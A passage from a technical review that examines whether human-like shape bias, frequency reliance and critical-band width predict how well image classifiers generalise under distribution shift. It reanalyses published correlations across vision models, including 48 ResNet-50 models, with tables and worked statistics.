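That figure comes from a fit to only between seven and ten networks. The series has ten ResNet-50 models, with training budgets from 0 (no adversarial training) to 5. The three with the largest budgets, including the one with the doubtful bandwidth of 5.98 octaves, may not have been tested.

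A linear model with three predictors can fit so few points well by chance. If k predictors are pure noise and there are n networks, the expected share of variance explained is k/(n − 1). Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

The table applies both formulas to the two results, with k = 3.

| Outcome | Networks | Reported R² (%) | Expected from noise (%) | Adjusted R² (%) |
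|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 76 | 51 | 4 | 49 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 10 | 66 | 33 | 49 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 7 | 66 | 50 | 32 |

The regression as a whole is not significant at the 5% level with either ten or seven networks. Its F statistic is 3.9 with ten, where significance requires 4.8, and 1.9 with seven, where it requires 9.3.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Subramanian and colleagues describe strong fits for bandwidth and for peak noise sensitivity separately, and they show only fits with p < 0.05/18. In a standard two-sided test on ten networks, a single predictor must explain about 69% of the variance to pass that threshold. Three predictors together cannot explain less than one of them alone, so the combined figure of 66% is too low. Perhaps it is already adjusted, or the fits used different sets of networks.

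The result also depends on the strength of the attack. In the main analysis, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about six times the more common limit of 4/255. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with the common limit, bandwidth and accuracy no longer correlated significantly in the adversarially trained networks. They attribute this to the attack being weak, since even light adversarial training was enough to resist it and the networks' scores hardly differed.

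Even if the relation is real, it runs against the hypothesis, because the more robust of these networks had wider bands, less like the human one. The widening does not appear to be steady, as the fitted curves in the supplement give bandwidths of 4.5, 4.6, 3.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.4 octaves for training budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Among the networks without adversarial training, by contrast, narrower bands went with higher accuracy under attack.

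Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless recommend looking for ways to narrow the band to make networks more robust. Their only evidence from a controlled change in training goes against this recommendation, because adversarial training made networks more robust but widened the band. They acknowledge that further experiments are needed to show whether the relation is causal.

### A comparison of 1,200 models

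Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, reported in the workshop paper *VFA*, that relates the biases directly to accuracy under shift. They measured more than 1,200 models with the critical-band method of Subramanian and colleagues and averaged each model's accuracy over the 17 test sets. Bandwidth had a correlation of −0.4 with this average, so models with narrower bands tended to be more accurate. The correlation for shape bias was 0.13.

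The first correlation, which the paper calls strong, explains 16% of the variance, and shape bias explains under 2%. With 1,200 independent models, even a correlation of 0.13 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it would barely help predict how well a particular model generalises.

Larger models had narrower bands, and Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues extrapolate that a model with about 31 billion parameters would reach the human width of one octave. Models trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, also had narrower bands than models trained without it.

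The paper also gives figures for several large vision transformers of similar size. BEiT and BEiT-V2 learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and BEiT-V2 is also trained with guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP.

| Observer | Bandwidth (octaves) | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
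| People | 1.00 | 0.96 | 73.0 |
| Original ViT-L/16 | 3.51 | 0.54 | 72.0 |
| BEiT | 2.56 | 0.44 | 49.0 |
| BEiT-V2, without ImageNet-22K | 2.11 | 0.54 | 73.3 |
| BEiT-V2, with ImageNet-22K | 0.83 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.89 | 0.57 | 69.3 |
| OpenCLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 3.75 | 0.47 | 71.8 |

BEiT has a band almost an octave narrower than the original ViT-L/16, yet it is 23 percentage points less accurate. Its lower shape bias is more consistent with the hypothesis. Adding ImageNet-22K to the training of BEiT-V2 reduced the bandwidth by more than half, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Fine-tuning OpenCLIP on ImageNet moved both biases away from the human values, yet accuracy rose by 2.5 points. This last comparison is confounded because fine-tuning also teaches the model the ImageNet classes from which the 16 test categories derive.

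BEiT-V2 also shows that the extrapolation to 31 billion parameters is unreliable. It has roughly 300 million parameters, about a hundredth as many, yet its band is already narrower than the human one.

### Ordinary accuracy as a rival predictor

A bias is useful for predicting generalisation only if it adds information that simpler predictors lack. The simplest predictor is accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, which researchers usually know before they measure anything else.

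Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They separated natural shifts, where the test pictures are unmodified photographs or video frames, from synthetic shifts, where the pictures have been altered. For four natural shifts, they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted set against its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set. They then fitted a line to the standard models, those trained without extra data or special robustness methods.

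The fit was close, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Standard models of different architectures lay on nearly the same line. When a new architecture did better under shift, its higher ordinary accuracy usually predicted the size of the improvement.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other tasks. The correlations held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. They were weaker for some artificial distortions of small images and for a set of tissue images.

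Because ordinary accuracy predicts so much, Taori and colleagues treat it as a confounder and measure robustness relative to it. Let acc₁ be a model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy under shift, and β(x) the accuracy under shift that the fitted line predicts for a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on ordinary photographs, and 75% and 76% under a shift. If the line predicts 65% and 78% under the shift, their effective robustness is +10 and −2 points. The second model is slightly more accurate under the shift, but only the first does better than its accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict.

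A training method with a high ρ may still lower both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ compared with the same model without the method. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better accuracy even on the difficult frames.

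On the natural shifts, most methods for improving robustness left models close to the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, but their gains were small. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had one of the largest gains, at 2.1 points.

An r² of 0.95 is not directly comparable with the 16% for bandwidth, because the close fits come from standard models on natural photographs, while the 17 test sets consist mostly of altered pictures and the 1,200 models include many with unusual training. On artificial corruptions, Taori and colleagues found several specially trained models well above the line. Ordinary accuracy therefore leaves more to explain on the kind of test where the bias hypothesis is most relevant.

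On the renditions in ImageNet-R, for example, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Adversarial training usually raises shape bias, so the hypothesis predicts a gain on this set. Extra training data produced a larger gain, up to 29.1 points, although not in every model.

Robustness to natural shifts is also only weakly related to robustness to synthetic ones. Taori and colleagues found that models' effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with their effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with their effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Even a bias that predicted robustness to noise perfectly might therefore be of little use for predicting robustness on new photographs.

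### How scale and data can produce the correlations

Larger models and models trained on more data tend to have more human-like biases and higher accuracy under shift, so model size and training set size are both possible confounders.

Partial correlation shows how much of a correlation a confounder can account for. Write r_xy for the correlation between bias x and accuracy y, and let z be a third variable such as the scale of training. The correlation that remains after allowing for z is

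r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose, hypothetically, that scale has a correlation of −0.5 with bandwidth and 0.8 with accuracy under shift. The product is −0.4, the same correlation that Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues found between bandwidth and accuracy, so the partial correlation controlling for scale would be 0. Moderate correlations like these would therefore be enough to remove the whole effect. The study's regression cannot rule this out because it pools all the models without adjusting for size, data or ordinary accuracy.

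Training data could plausibly affect both quantities. Web collections contain many noisy and blurred pictures, so a model trained on them learns to recognise objects despite noise. It should then tolerate more noise in the critical-band test and do well on noisy test photographs. Web collections also include drawings and other renditions, for which the texture of the real object is a poor guide to the class.

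The way bandwidth is measured adds to the problem. The critical-band test uses grey, low-contrast, noisy photographs, and the 17 test sets include photographs with each of these changes. A model that handles them well will tend to score well on both measures. The test also fixes its threshold at 50% accuracy, so a model that starts with higher accuracy needs more noise to fall below it. General ability alone can therefore make a band look narrower.

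The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. When Taori and colleagues trained models on between half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so it had no advantage over the line either. They suggest that image diversity or label quality may matter more than the number of images. This makes confounding harder to remove, because a study can adjust for the number of training images far more easily than for their variety. Comparing models that share an architecture and training images, as Gavrikov and Keuper do, avoids much of this difficulty.

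### Accurate models that do not fail like people

If models generalise because they process images as humans do, the most accurate models under shift should also behave most like people. Accuracy alone cannot show whether they do, because a model and a person can each classify 80% of images correctly and get entirely different images wrong.

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance predicts. If o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then

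κ = (o − e)/(1 − e).

Suppose a person classifies 90% of the pictures correctly and a model 80%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues found that whether more robust models made more human-like errors depended on the test set. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass images, accuracy predicted error consistency with people almost perfectly. These are the five sets on which people were more robust than the models, and all of them preserve an object's overall shape better than its fine texture. This is what one would expect if the hypothesis were true. On the other 12 sets, which include noise, low contrast, rotation and stylised pictures, the more robust models made no more human-like errors than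 the others.

Models trained on web-scale data have since moved further from the human pattern. Li and colleagues tested models and people on photographs distorted in six ways. The distortions replace parts of the photograph with small pictures, cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, cut it into bent vertical lines, shift its colours and segments, or impose a checkerboard of light and dark. The best model was far ahead of the best person on the stickers, shapes and checkerboard, and about level on the other three. Yet error consistency between models and people was only 0 to 0.4, about the same as in the 2021 comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now use several strategies, probably including the use of background clues, and that higher accuracy on such tests indicates less human-like vision.

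Pooling results across distortions can hide differences between models, because a given noise level and a given blur level may differ greatly in difficulty. To avoid this, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 human data and ordered the conditions by how far each reduced people's accuracy, relative to the spread of their scores on undistorted pictures. The conditions fell into four groups, from those that barely affected accuracy to those that made pictures unrecognisable. For the two middle groups, they compared models with people using error consistency and a measure of how often both choose the same wrong class.

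Models trained on images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell close to zero for blur and noise. No model in either group agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

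The result for moderate distortion fits poorly with the idea that shape bias makes a model human-like in general, since vision transformers usually have more shape bias than convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Shape and texture usually indicate the same class in a mildly distorted photograph, so people and networks may reach the same answers from different cues. People may also use texture when the distortion is mild.

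Training for robustness does not necessarily make errors more human-like either. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined which classes people and networks confuse in distorted photographs, and whether they mistake one class for the other more often than the reverse. People showed a weak asymmetry of this kind in 71% of class pairs. Networks trained on mixtures of noise were more accurate than people, but showed such an asymmetry in only 58% of pairs.

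## Forty-eight ResNet-50 models compared: shape bias

Gavrikov and Keuper compare 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training, so differences in architecture cannot produce a correlation between shape bias and accuracy.

### Design of the comparison

Gavrikov and Keuper left out versions of ResNet-50 with a different activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), because even small changes like this can have large effects. They also left out models trained on pictures from outside ImageNet, which might include sketches and paintings like those in the tests.

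| Category | Models | What is different about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | nothing: the original method |
| Augmentation | 12 | distorted, mixed or repainted copies of the images |
| Stylized | 3 | Stylized ImageNet, alone or with photographs |
| Adversarial training | 15 | attacks of various strengths |
| Contrastive learning | 6 | features learned without labels, then a classification layer trained with them |
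| Training recipes | 10 | newer combinations of techniques |
| Random filters | 1 | convolution filters fixed at random values |

The ten tests form four groups, and a model's score for each group is its average accuracy on that group's tests. The in-distribution group contains the validation set, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-ReaL. The robustness group contains ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-A. The concepts group contains ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet. The fourth group contains only the PGD attack.

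Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves, on one computer system and with one procedure for preparing the images. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 × 224, except in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, where the images already have the right size. Some earlier studies resized and cropped these images a second time, which loses detail and makes the scores hard to compare with those for undistorted photographs. Copying scores from several publications brings such differences into the comparison.

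They then calculate the Spearman correlation between each bias and each group score, and use the permutation test to decide whether each correlation is significant at the 5% level.

Fixing the architecture removes a confounder, but it also discards some evidence. If a design generalises better because it makes a network more shape-biased, a study of a single design cannot detect that effect. Measurements by Kim and colleagues show how much the design can matter. BagNet-9 classifies an image from patches 9 pixels wide, so it cannot use the overall shape of an object. It has a shape bias of 0.07 and an ImageNet accuracy of 46%. Inception-v3, whose later layers respond to the whole image, has a shape bias of 0.50 and an accuracy of 77%. Both networks had the same simple augmentation, random cropping.

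### Shape bias and ordinary accuracy

The table gives the correlations with shape bias reported in Gavrikov and Keuper's conference poster. "n.s." means the correlation was not significant, which does not imply that it was zero.

| Test group | All 48 models | Adversarially trained (15) | Others (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Robustness | −0.53 | −0.91 | n.s. |
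| Concepts | n.s. | n.s. | 0.41 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | n.s. | n.s. |

Shape bias is most strongly related to in-distribution accuracy. Models with a stronger, more human-like shape bias classify ordinary photographs less accurately. Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised at how steady the decline was, and they ask whether a strongly shape-biased network can do well on ImageNet without extra data. Their most shape-biased model, trained only on Stylized ImageNet, has a shape bias of 0.81 and an accuracy of 60%.

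One training experiment is consistent with this. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained on ImageNet pictures whose patches had been shuffled to destroy shape, and others trained on pictures stylised to destroy texture. The networks trained on shuffled patches were more accurate on the original images. Texture therefore seems to be a good guide to the ImageNet classes, although shuffled pictures may also look more like photographs than stylised ones do.

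The correlation has a different sign across architectures. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found a positive correlation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy in 624 models. Most of those with a shape bias above 0.4 were more than 80% accurate. Kim and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations with the same test images. Among 32 ResNet-50 models with different training, accuracy rose with texture preference. When they varied the architecture and kept the training method fixed, accuracy rose with shape preference.

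So the sign of the correlation depends on what makes the models differ, even among the 48. The ten training recipes have low shape bias (0.13 to 0.21) and high accuracy on the validation set (78 to 80%), and they account for most of the correlation of −0.60 among the 33 models without adversarial training. Recalculated from the tables in the supplement, the correlation is about −0.20 for the other 23 models and about +0.27 within the ten recipes, and neither is significant. The most texture-biased of the ten recipes is also the least accurate.

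The negative correlation thus comes largely from two separate effects. Adversarial training raises shape bias and lowers accuracy, as Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) also found in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of 326 models. The newer recipes raise accuracy but leave shape bias slightly below the baseline's. Neither effect implies that shape bias itself reduces accuracy.

The pattern is similar on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. Only strongly texture-biased models do noticeably better on it than the rest. The best model, trained with a recipe from the torchvision library, has a shape bias of 0.17 and an accuracy of 16.7%. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some texture bias may be necessary for these images but is not enough, since the most texture-biased model, with a shape bias of 0.13, scores only 6.4%.

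A simpler explanation is that the recipes do well for some reason other than their shape bias. All ten beat the other 38 models on ImageNet-A. An augmentation designed to increase texture bias gave a similar shape bias, 0.20, but an accuracy of only 2.3%.

### The inverted U in adversarially trained models

The adversarially trained models come from a single series and differ mainly in the attack used during training. The attack's budget limits either the largest change to any colour value (ℓ∞) or the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares (ℓ2). Gavrikov and Keuper saw no notable difference between the two kinds. The table shows the ℓ∞ models, with budgets in 255ths of the brightness range, and the model from the same series with a budget of zero. The last column gives accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

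| Training budget | Shape bias | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Concepts (%) | PGD attack (%) | Accuracy kept under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 88 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 36.5 | 66.4 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 96 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 52.6 | 96 |

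For concepts and adversarial attacks, accuracy rises with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then falls. This relation is very regular, but the corresponding entries in the earlier table are "n.s." because a rank correlation measures only steady increase or decrease. Gavrikov and Keuper describe an inverted U for all four groups, but for ordinary photographs and corruptions the published figures mostly show a decline.

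They suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best against attacks. The last column supports another explanation. As the training budget grows, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under attack never falls, and it is 96% at the largest budget. Ordinary accuracy does fall, and this limits accuracy under attack, because a model can hardly classify more images correctly under attack than without one. The rising share and the falling ordinary accuracy together produce a peak in accuracy under attack, so balanced cues need not play a special role.

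The attack budget used in training changes both shape bias and accuracy, along with much else in the network. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) measures how much a ResNet-50 depends on each layer by replacing that layer's weights with random ones. Adversarial training increased this dependence in proportion to the attack budget. Since shape bias is one of several properties that change with the budget, this series of models cannot show which of them affects accuracy.

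### Concepts without adversarial training

Shape bias should help most with the concepts group, whose pictures keep an object's shape but change its texture. Among the 33 models without adversarial training, shape bias correlates moderately (0.41) with average accuracy on the group's three sets.

Most of the correlation, however, comes from Stylized ImageNet. Calculated separately from the supplement's tables, the correlation is 0.62 for Stylized ImageNet, 0.15 for ImageNet-R and 0.09 for ImageNet-Sketch, and only the first is significant. Shape bias alone therefore barely helps predict a model's accuracy on real sketches. Accuracy on Stylized ImageNet also varies far more between models, from 30 to 91%, so it dominates the average. Stylized ImageNet is the least independent of the three tests because its images, like the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, were made with style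 transfer.

### What pairs of models can refute

Comparing individual models can answer questions that a correlation leaves open. The table lists some models with similar shape bias but very different accuracy, and two with similar accuracy but very different shape bias.

| Model | Shape bias | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| Noise training | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 |
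| Adversarial training, ℓ2, budget 1 | 0.48 | 70.4 | 38.8 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 0.23 | 77.4 | 51.9 |
| Recipe A1 | 0.21 | 80.1 | 50.9 |
| Baseline | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
| Recipe A3 | 0.13 | 77.6 | 41.0 |

DeepAugment, AugMix and PixMix are augmentation methods. DeepAugment passes photographs through image-processing networks that it has perturbed, AugMix blends several altered versions of a photograph, and PixMix mixes in intricate pictures unrelated to the class. A1 and A3 are training recipes from timm, a library of image models.

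The first three models have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C differ by up to 20.7 points. Training differences that barely affect shape bias can therefore account for two-thirds of the 30.8-point range across all 48 models. A shape bias of about 0.5 is not enough to make a model robust to corruption. A shape bias of 0.81 is not enough either, since the model trained only on Stylized ImageNet has that bias and does slightly worse than the baseline.

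Recipe A1 has the same shape bias as the baseline but beats it by 9.8 points, so a network does not need more shape bias to become much more robust. Part of this gain may come from A1's higher ordinary accuracy. PixMix is a cleaner case because its ordinary accuracy is only 1.2 points above the baseline's. Its shape bias is only 0.02 higher, but it gains 10.8 points on ImageNet-C.

The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that high accuracy on ImageNet-C requires a minimum level of shape bias. Only four of the 48 models exceed 54% accuracy, and all four have a shape bias of at least 0.32. With so few models, this could be a coincidence.

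The pairs also don't rule out a causal effect of shape bias. Suppose that accuracy on corrupted images is the sum of contributions from shape bias and from everything else in training. Comparing two models with the same shape bias then shows how large the other contributions can be, but not how much shape bias contributes. AugMix alone has a shape bias of 0.30 and an accuracy of 50.8% on ImageNet-C, DeepAugment has 0.39 and 54.4%, and the two combined have 0.52 and 59.5%. Accuracy rises with shape bias, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would also do so if more augmentation made a model more robust by itself and raised its shape bias as a by-product.

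*The Shape of Events* (2026) compares several ways of raising shape bias in a smaller network, ResNet-34, from a baseline of 0.21. Adversarial training raised it to 0.57 but caused the largest loss of accuracy when the colours of the test images were rotated. Training on Stylized ImageNet raised it to 0.43 and left robustness to colour changes at the baseline's level. Both did worse than the baseline on 12 of 19 other recognition tasks. A third method, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network, reached up to 0.49 and avoided these losses. Knowing only that a method raised shape bias would not have been enough to predict its side effects.

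### How pooling misleads

Adversarially trained models differ from the others in so many ways that pooling the two groups can completely change a correlation, even when all the models share an architecture. Pooling different architectures causes the same problem.

Across all 48 models, shape bias has a correlation of 0.47 with accuracy under attack, but there is no significant correlation within either the adversarially trained models or the others. The adversarially trained models have an average shape bias of 0.43 and an average accuracy under attack of 54%, compared with 0.27 and 27% for the others. This difference between the groups is enough to produce a positive correlation when they are pooled. The pooled correlation therefore reflects the effect of adversarial training on accuracy under attack.

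Shape bias has a correlation of 0.41 with scores on the concepts datasets when the adversarially trained models are excluded. Including them hides this correlation, because they combine high shape bias with mediocre scores on these datasets.

A correlation across all models can have the opposite sign to the correlation within one group. According to the poster, the correlation between high-frequency reliance and accuracy under attack is −0.40 across all models but 0.53 among those without adversarial training.

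The pooled correlation of −0.53 between shape bias and robustness comes from the adversarially trained group, where the correlation is −0.91. The other 33 models show no significant relation, so the pooled figure alone is not evidence that shape bias makes models more fragile in general.

### Ordinary accuracy as predictor and as confounder

As in the comparisons across architectures, ordinary accuracy is a good predictor of results on other tests. Gavrikov and Keuper report that accuracy on the ImageNet validation set has an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding Stylized ImageNet and PGD, with which it has no significant correlation. Two of those tests, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-ReaL, are near-copies of the validation set, which raises the average a little. ImageNet-C̄ has a higher average correlation, 0.83, and needs less computation than ImageNet-C, so Gavrikov and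 Keuper recommend it to researchers who can run only one robustness test.

Ordinary accuracy is such a strong predictor that it can hide a weaker effect of shape bias. The models trained with the training recipes have low shape bias, but they do well on corrupted images because they are better classifiers in general. They therefore lower the simple correlation between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images, even if shape bias helps among models with equal ordinary accuracy.

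The published tables suggest that differences in validation accuracy mask a link between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C. Across the 33 models without adversarial training, the correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy is only 0.09. Shape bias has a correlation of −0.66 with validation accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.59 with ImageNet-C accuracy. The partial correlation calculated from these figures, which controls for validation accuracy, is about 0.8 between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy.

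The effect is easy to see in models that are about equally good at ordinary photographs. Fourteen of the 33 have a validation accuracy between 75 and 78%. Among these, shape bias has the following correlations with accuracy under shift:

| Test | All 33 models | The 14 with similar ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.09 | 0.89 |

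This is better evidence for the hypothesis than any of the original correlations. At least within this group, shape bias seems to add a good deal of information about a model's robustness beyond its ordinary accuracy. The result should be treated as exploratory because the range of accuracies was chosen after the data were available. Widening the range to 74 to 78% gives 19 models and a correlation of 0.78 for ImageNet-C.

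Heavy augmentation could also explain the pattern, because it may raise shape bias and, separately, prepare a model for distorted test images. Among the 14 models, those with the highest shape bias were all trained with heavy augmentation, and those with the lowest had little or none aimed at robustness. PixMix has low shape bias but high robustness, which shows that the two effects can occur separately. The pattern also does not extend to adversarially trained models under attack. One with a shape bias of 0.24 and a validation accuracy of 75.6% withstands the PGD attack on 46.9% of images, against 22.3% for PixMix at nearly the same shape bias.

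### More data and another architecture

Earlier comparisons had found that models trained on more images tend to have more shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper checked this with a ResNet-50 that was not among their 48 models and was trained with 100 million additional images from Flickr. They call the training method self-supervised, but the work they cite describes semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images. The model did better than the baseline on most tests, but its shape bias was still 0.21. This one result does not disprove the trend, but it shows that extra data can improve generalisation without making a network more shape-biased.

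The supplement also reports tests on vision transformers of one size, ViT-B/16, trained only on the standard ImageNet images, to check whether the results depend on ResNet-50. These models come from five lines of work: AugReg, a study of augmentation and regularisation; Masked Autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches; DINO, which learns without labels; DeiT, a recipe for training transformers with limited data; and an optimisation method called sharpness-aware minimisation. The supplement shows their results in scatterplots beside those of the ResNet-50 models and describes them as consistent with the main study. This sample of training methods could reveal large differences between the architectures, but it is too small to establish a correlation within transformers. It also includes no series of adversarially trained models, which produced the most regular patterns in the main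 study.

### Limits of the study

The 15 adversarially trained models share all their training settings except those of the attack, and Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that this group is extremely homogeneous. The correlation of −0.98 therefore mostly shows the effect of changing the attack settings, and is weaker evidence than the same correlation across 15 unrelated models would be. Among the other models, three use the same contrastive method, trained for 100, 300 and 1,000 passes through the data, and two use PixMix with different lengths of training. A permutation test treats all of these models as independent, so it overstates how certain the results are.

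The remaining models have the opposite problem, because they differ from the baseline in many ways at once. Recipe A1 combines three augmentations that the baseline lacks, a different loss function, a different optimiser and 600 passes through the data (Kim et al.). When A1 is more robust, this comparison can't show which change was responsible.

Gavrikov and Keuper correlate six measures (shape bias, two kinds of frequency reliance and three properties of the critical band) with results on four groups of tests. They do this for all models, for the adversarially trained ones and for the others, which gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 correlations. If none of the relations were real, about 3.6 correlations would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Since 40 are significant, chance cannot explain most of them, but it could explain some of the weaker ones. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold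 by 72, which gives 0.0007. The correlation of −0.60 with in-distribution accuracy remains significant under this correction, but the correlation of 0.41 with concepts does not, because its p-value is roughly 0.02.

Small groups also make real relations easy to miss. With 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. *BiasBed* (2023), a testbed for training methods that reduce texture bias, includes formal hypothesis tests in its protocol because meaningful comparisons between such methods are difficult.

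The range of shape bias is narrow. Of the 33 models without adversarial training, 29 score 0.35 or less, and none of the 48 comes close to the human score of 0.96. The study provides little evidence about how a ResNet-50 with human-like shape bias would generalise, because nobody has produced one that also classifies ordinary photographs well.

No one intervened on shape bias either. Gavrikov and Keuper collected models that other researchers had trained for other purposes, and they say that their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect.

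Their conclusion that no single bias explains generalisation also depends on a very high standard. Ideally, they write, a bias worth building into training would be causally related to every aspect of generalisation, and more of it would always be better. Ordinary accuracy does not meet this standard either, as it has no significant correlation with accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is also unrelated to most of the other tests, which limits how well any quantity could do. If two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the squares of a third quantity's correlations with them cannot add up to more than 1, so it cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both. A bias could therefore predict accuracy on corruptions and sketches very well and still fail to explain generalisation as a whole.

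## The same 48 models: frequency reliance and the critical band

Besides shape bias, Gavrikov and Keuper measured frequency reliance and the critical band in all 48 ResNet-50 models. The table gives their poster's correlations between frequency reliance and accuracy. "AT" stands for the 15 adversarially trained models, and "n.s." again means not significant.

| Test group | Low frequency: all 48 | AT | Others | High frequency: all 48 | AT | Others |
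|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | n.s. | −0.99 | n.s. | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | n.s. | −0.91 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Concepts | 0.29 | n.s. | 0.61 | 0.53 | n.s. | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | n.s. | 0.53 | −0.40 | −0.59 | 0.53 |

### Low-frequency reliance

Across all 48 models, low-frequency reliance is clearly related only to accuracy under adversarial attack. If classifiers fail because they depend on fine detail, models that cope better without it should generalise better on the other tests too. Gavrikov and Keuper find the relation with adversarial accuracy intuitive, since most attacks mainly alter high frequencies. The correlation of 0.29 with the concepts group is barely significant, and they don't consider it meaningful.

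Low-frequency reliance itself protects a model less than the correlation of 0.73 suggests. AugMix has a score of 0.74 and classifies 31.0% of images correctly under attack, while an adversarially trained model with a slightly lower score, 0.72, classifies 61.2% correctly. Adversarial training evidently also protects models in some other way. The correlation is still 0.53 among the 33 models without adversarial training, so the difference between the two groups does not explain all of the overall correlation.

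The hypothesis has more support among those 33 models than in the full set. Low-frequency reliance correlates moderately with accuracy on every test group except the in-distribution one. It also correlates more strongly than shape bias with accuracy on images not made with style transfer. Its correlations, calculated from the supplement's tables, are 0.65 on ImageNet-R and 0.43 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for shape bias.

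Some of this comes from the six contrastive models, which have low scores (0.43 to 0.56) and mostly do poorly on renditions and sketches. But the difference between types of training doesn't explain all of it, because low-frequency reliance also has a correlation of 0.66 with ImageNet-C accuracy among the 12 augmentation models alone. A model can still improve without a higher score. Recipe A1 is much more robust to corruption than the baseline, and both score 0.63.

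The relation is curved in the adversarially trained models. The next table shows part of the ℓ2 series, in which the budget limits the overall size of the change to each image.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | Low-frequency reliance | Bandwidth (octaves) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Concepts (%) | PGD attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 5.67 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 5.91 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 46.9 |
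| 0.25 | 0.72 | 7.86 | 74.1 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.86 | 70.4 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 7.47 | 62.8 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 59.5 |
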